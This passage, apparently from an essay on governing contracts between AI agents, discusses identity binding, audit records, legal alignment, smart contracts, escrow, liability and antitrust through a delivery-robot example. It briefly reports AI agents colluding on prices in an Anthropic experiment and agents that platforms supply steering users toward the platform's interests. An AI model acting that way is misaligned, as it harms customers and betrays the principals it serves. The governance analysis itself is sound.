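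A rule against breaking things would not be enough. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients need urgently, breaking the vase hardly matters, unless the patients consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose building AI that can consult outside sources of norms, as the worker does.

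Suppose the robot belongs to a delivery company, whose agent has agreed with a customer's agent to move 100 boxes at $2 each. Going round the vase would cost the company an extra $50, and the vase is worth $500. Under the written terms, the company is $50 better off if the robot breaks the vase. An implied duty to pay for damage removes that incentive if the customer has more than a 10% chance of collecting the $500.

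Adding incentives to the contract can make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which gives them a reason to recommend unnecessary repairs. A bonus for speed could similarly make the delivery company less careful. If care cannot be measured, a weaker reward for speed may be better, even though speed is easy to measure.

The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, because a judge will know more after the event than they do when they write the contract. But that only works if the customer can find the company, prove what happened, get a ruling and collect the money.

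### An identity that outlasts the session

An operator can create an agent for one deal and shut it down afterwards. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity binding, which links an agent to a legally recognised person or company. A trusted intermediary could keep the link private and disclose it only in a dispute. The paper also proposes agent IDs, which would identify a particular running copy of an agent and could carry certificates of facts about it, such as how much autonomy it has.

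Banks already check their customers' identities and many websites require a login, but a login token for one service doesn't identify the agent to anyone else. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also lists agent identity standards among the gaps.

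In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest giving agents identifiers that work across platforms, along with signed credentials. For example, a marketplace could certify that a seller had completed its earlier deals. A buyer could check the signature but would still have to trust the marketplace. Chan and colleagues point to TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checks. One study found that sites certified by TRUSTe were less trustworthy than uncertified sites.

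Dafoe and colleagues describe reputation as an asset that an agent can put up as collateral, but a reputation that the agent's operator can abandon is poor collateral. Blycha and colleagues propose a national register that ties every agent to a legal person and bars anyone whose agents have lost their registration from registering new ones. The delivery company could then no longer escape its record by replacing its agent, although its owners might still set up a new company.

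### A record of what was done

The customer next has to show that the robot broke the vase. In Blycha and colleagues' design, a checkpoint separate from the agent records each act that the contract covers, including the agent's identity, the clause that applied, the decision, the time and a digest of the message. The digest is a short code calculated from the message, so if someone later alters the message, the two will no longer match. The record remains even if the agent existed for only thirty seconds. Tomašev and colleagues also propose tamper-proof ledgers and audit trails in a standard format.

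Chan and colleagues discuss smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. These can already move money between agents, but they also need reliable information about physical conditions, which is harder to provide. In the delivery example, a camera would have to report the broken vase. If the camera belongs to the delivery company, the customer has to trust the company's report, because a tamper-proof blockchain preserves false reports as well as true ones.

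Detailed records can also expose a principal's plans or finances. Blycha and colleagues would leave the content of messages with the parties unless their contract requires a recording. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let an agent prove it can afford a purchase without revealing its budget. This would address part of the problem with readable programs, which is that a buyer's code might reveal the most the buyer would pay.

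### Someone to interpret disputed terms

The parties may agree that the robot hit the vase but disagree about whether the company owes anything. Courts have methods for settling such questions, and some researchers want AI systems to use them too. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field, known there as legal alignment, which covers designing AI systems to follow the law, interpret unclear instructions as lawyers do and borrow useful legal structures. For instance, the law of agency sometimes requires a human agent to ask the principal for clarification. A robot with a similar duty could stop and ask whether the boxes were urgent.

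Legal alignment, a kind of built-in goal, could make contracts work better, because principals can leave more out of the contract if both agents respect ordinary legal duties. But Kolt and colleagues describe a research programme more than a finished method. Some developers' written rules for models include obeying the law, yet current systems are not generally built to do so. Existing tests of compliance cover narrow areas, such as European privacy law. Agents that trade across borders would also have to work out which country's law applies.

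Neither party is likely to accept the other's agent as the judge. Tomašev and colleagues propose a three-level system in which automated monitors enforce simple rules, automated adjudicators freeze payments and collect evidence, and human experts decide the hardest cases. If an expert's decision costs $100 and one job in fifty needs one, expert decisions add an average of $2 per job. That is affordable for a $200 delivery but not for a ten-cent trade, so for very small deals the automated ruling would usually be final.

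### Code that executes itself

A smart contract could count the boxes and release $2 for each. The company would get its money at once, and the customer could not refuse to pay. But the same code would pay in full for a delivery that destroyed the vase. A clause that deducts the cost of any damage would fix this but also penalise the company for breaking a vase to get medical equipment through in time. A duty to "take reasonable care" covers both cases, but neither side can be sure what it requires until somebody decides.

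In the CT-Bench experiments, code contracts led to more cooperation than natural-language ones, but the board game had fixed rules and no unforeseen events like the one with the vase. The advantage may not extend to work where such events are common.

Blycha and colleagues propose combining the two. Their checkpoint compares each act with machine-readable clauses and can allow it, deny it, pass it to a person or forward it to another system responsible for that contract. A machine-learning model may help assess an act, but it can only make the outcome stricter than the clauses alone would. If the parties' systems do not run the same clauses, the ordinary-language wording takes priority.

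Nobody has shown that this works for contracts between companies. The closest evidence that Blycha and colleagues cite is a study by Kereopa-Yorke and Praino, who put a layer of fixed rules around four language models that gave public-sector advice. The layer improved every model across about 12,600 scored responses. But it handled only single questions, and the researchers' recommendations exclude agents that take actions. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation of their own system as an open question.

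### A penalty that reaches someone

The simplest way to secure payment is to hold the money before the work starts. If an escrow service holds the delivery company's $200 fee, the company risks losing $200 to save $50. That deters the company if the customer has more than a one in four chance of proving the damage, but $200 doesn't cover a $500 vase. A $500 deposit would, though the company would have to tie up more than twice its fee.

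Escrow, deposits and refunds for fraudulent card payments already exist. Chan and colleagues propose extending refunds to "rollbacks", which would undo an agent's actions after a malfunction or an attack. A rollback can return money but cannot undo physical damage, such as a broken vase. It could also make developers and users less careful, because somebody else would bear the cost of their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance with a deductible, so that users still pay part of each loss.

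Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that AI agents get no satisfaction from being paid. A financial penalty therefore has to influence the agent through its principal, who can choose a more careful agent or give it better instructions. The principal can also tell the agent about the legal consequences of breaking a contract, but Chan and colleagues doubt that language models will respond reliably to such threats.

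Exclusion from future business may deter a company more than losing a deposit. Tomašev and colleagues want regulators to be able to revoke an agent's credentials, and Blycha and colleagues want other companies' systems to refuse the agent's requests from then on. If the delivery company expects to earn $20 on each of its next 100 jobs, exclusion would cost it $2,000. But it would lose little if customers were willing to deal with unregistered agents. Tomašev and colleagues note that the law could ban such deals.

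### A person who is liable

If the deposit does not cover the loss, the customer needs somebody to sue for the rest. Kolt and colleagues note that AI systems are not currently legal actors, so the robot's agent cannot owe damages. They also stress that training agents to follow the law does not replace holding people liable. The delivery company is the obvious defendant, but it may blame the model's developer or the customer's vague instructions.

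Courts and legislators have only partly settled who is liable for what an agent does. Blycha and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that in 2024 rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, a US court allowed a claim to proceed that the software company Workday had acted as an employer's agent when it screened job applicants. Shahidi and colleagues describe a European directive that extends product liability to software and its updates. It is still contested whether liability should require negligence or whether developers and deployers should pay regardless of fault. Blycha and colleagues warn that liability regardless of fault could discourage companies from using agents unless they can trace responsibility and buy insurance.

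Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents cause harm together. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) observes that cheaper outsourcing does not settle who will take responsibility for an action when one party carries it out, another coordinates it and a third uses the result. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much like a corporation. Unlike a corporation, though, a temporary group of agents has no assets to pay with unless its members contribute to a common fund.

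How much of this a company can arrange itself depends on where its agents operate. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems run by one organisation, shared environments with agreed rules, and open networks with no central authority. A marketplace with agreed rules could require every user to prove its identity, pay a deposit and accept the marketplace's rulings. On an open network, companies would depend on public institutions, most of which have only been proposed.

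### If bargaining becomes almost free

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using markets is costly. Shahidi and colleagues think AI agents could greatly reduce those costs by finding partners, negotiating, writing contracts and checking compliance. The "Coasean singularity" of their title refers to this possibility. Suppose two travellers want the same room, which is worth $10 more to one of them. Neither would spend an hour negotiating over $10, but their agents could negotiate a payment at a cost of a few cents.

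People often settle early because their time is valuable. Agents could negotiate with many partners at once and start months before a deal is due. They could also rank thousands of jobs or applicants, so matching methods that few people have the patience for would become practical. But easy communication also causes problems, such as floods of AI-written job applications. Shahidi and colleagues regard the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

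*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that bargaining can fail even if it costs nothing. In its model, each firm that automates harms other firms through the market for their products. Agents that bargain for workers cannot solve this, because the harm passes between firms. An agreement among all the firms would also fail, because each firm does better by staying out.

The three-agent game with a mediator had the same problem, because an agent earned more by staying out while the others cooperated. Formal contracting prevents this by cancelling the contract if anyone refuses, but the other firms would then have to turn down a deal that might still benefit them.

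Easier bargaining may also favour people who are already well off. In Project Deal, the stronger model got better prices, and the people with the weaker one did not notice. Tomašev and colleagues worry that richer users will buy better agents and use the gains to extend their lead. They propose a "sandbox economy", a set of markets where agents trade, with safeguards that limit how far a crash could spread outside. Every user could start with the same amount of a special currency, which agents would spend on shared resources such as computing power. The aim is for nobody to prefer another user's purchases and remaining currency to their own. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a better agent would still bid more skilfully and people without agents would be left out.

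Platforms could gain power as well. The agents that a platform lends its users are convenient and well suited to the platform, but may steer users towards whatever benefits it. A platform can block users' own agents. If it also checks identities, keeps the records, holds the deposits and settles disputes, a user who distrusts it can do little except leave. Shahidi and colleagues therefore want regulators to require platforms to work with outside agents.

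### Contracts that harm everyone else

A contract that fines undercutting lets sellers keep their prices high. Their customers pay more, and some stop buying. In Anthropic's experiment, agents colluded on prices without a contract, but an enforceable contract would let sellers collude even if they never expected to meet again.

Courts can refuse to enforce such a contract. European law treats price-fixing agreements as void, and US courts will not enforce them either. Without the fine, each seller again gains by undercutting the other. Refusing enforcement therefore weakens a cartel even if no authority has discovered it. Sellers that compete repeatedly can still collude, because they can punish undercutting by cutting their own prices.

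Smart contracts weaken this protection, because if both sellers place deposits in one, the program can collect the fine without a court. An escrow service or marketplace could still refuse to host the contract, a regulator could revoke the agents' credentials, or the agents could refuse to sign. Kolt and colleagues argue that agents designed to obey the law might prevent price-fixing more effectively than authorities that bring one case at a time. But a company that profits from collusion has little reason to choose such an agent, so somebody else would have to require it.

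Blycha and colleagues' contracts can include a clause that applies current law to each act, which could make the checkpoint block an illegal payment. However, their public register contains no prices or contract text. This protects business secrets, but it would also stop a competition authority from finding a cartel by searching the register. The authority would need the power to demand the contract from the parties or whoever runs it for them.

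Some contracts harm outsiders without breaking any law, and Kolt and colleagues accept that law-abiding agents help only where the law covers the harmful conduct. Chan and colleagues warn that people less able to use cooperative technology could lose out. But refusing to enforce any agreement between competitors would block useful ones. Chan and colleagues suggest, for example, that agents running AI companies could promise not to build systems above a certain capability level without adequate safeguards, as long as their rivals did the same. Those companies would be agreeing to hold back, as members of a cartel do. Whoever decides whether to enforce the agreement has to work out who benefits from the restraint and who is harmed by it, and the contract alone may not show that.
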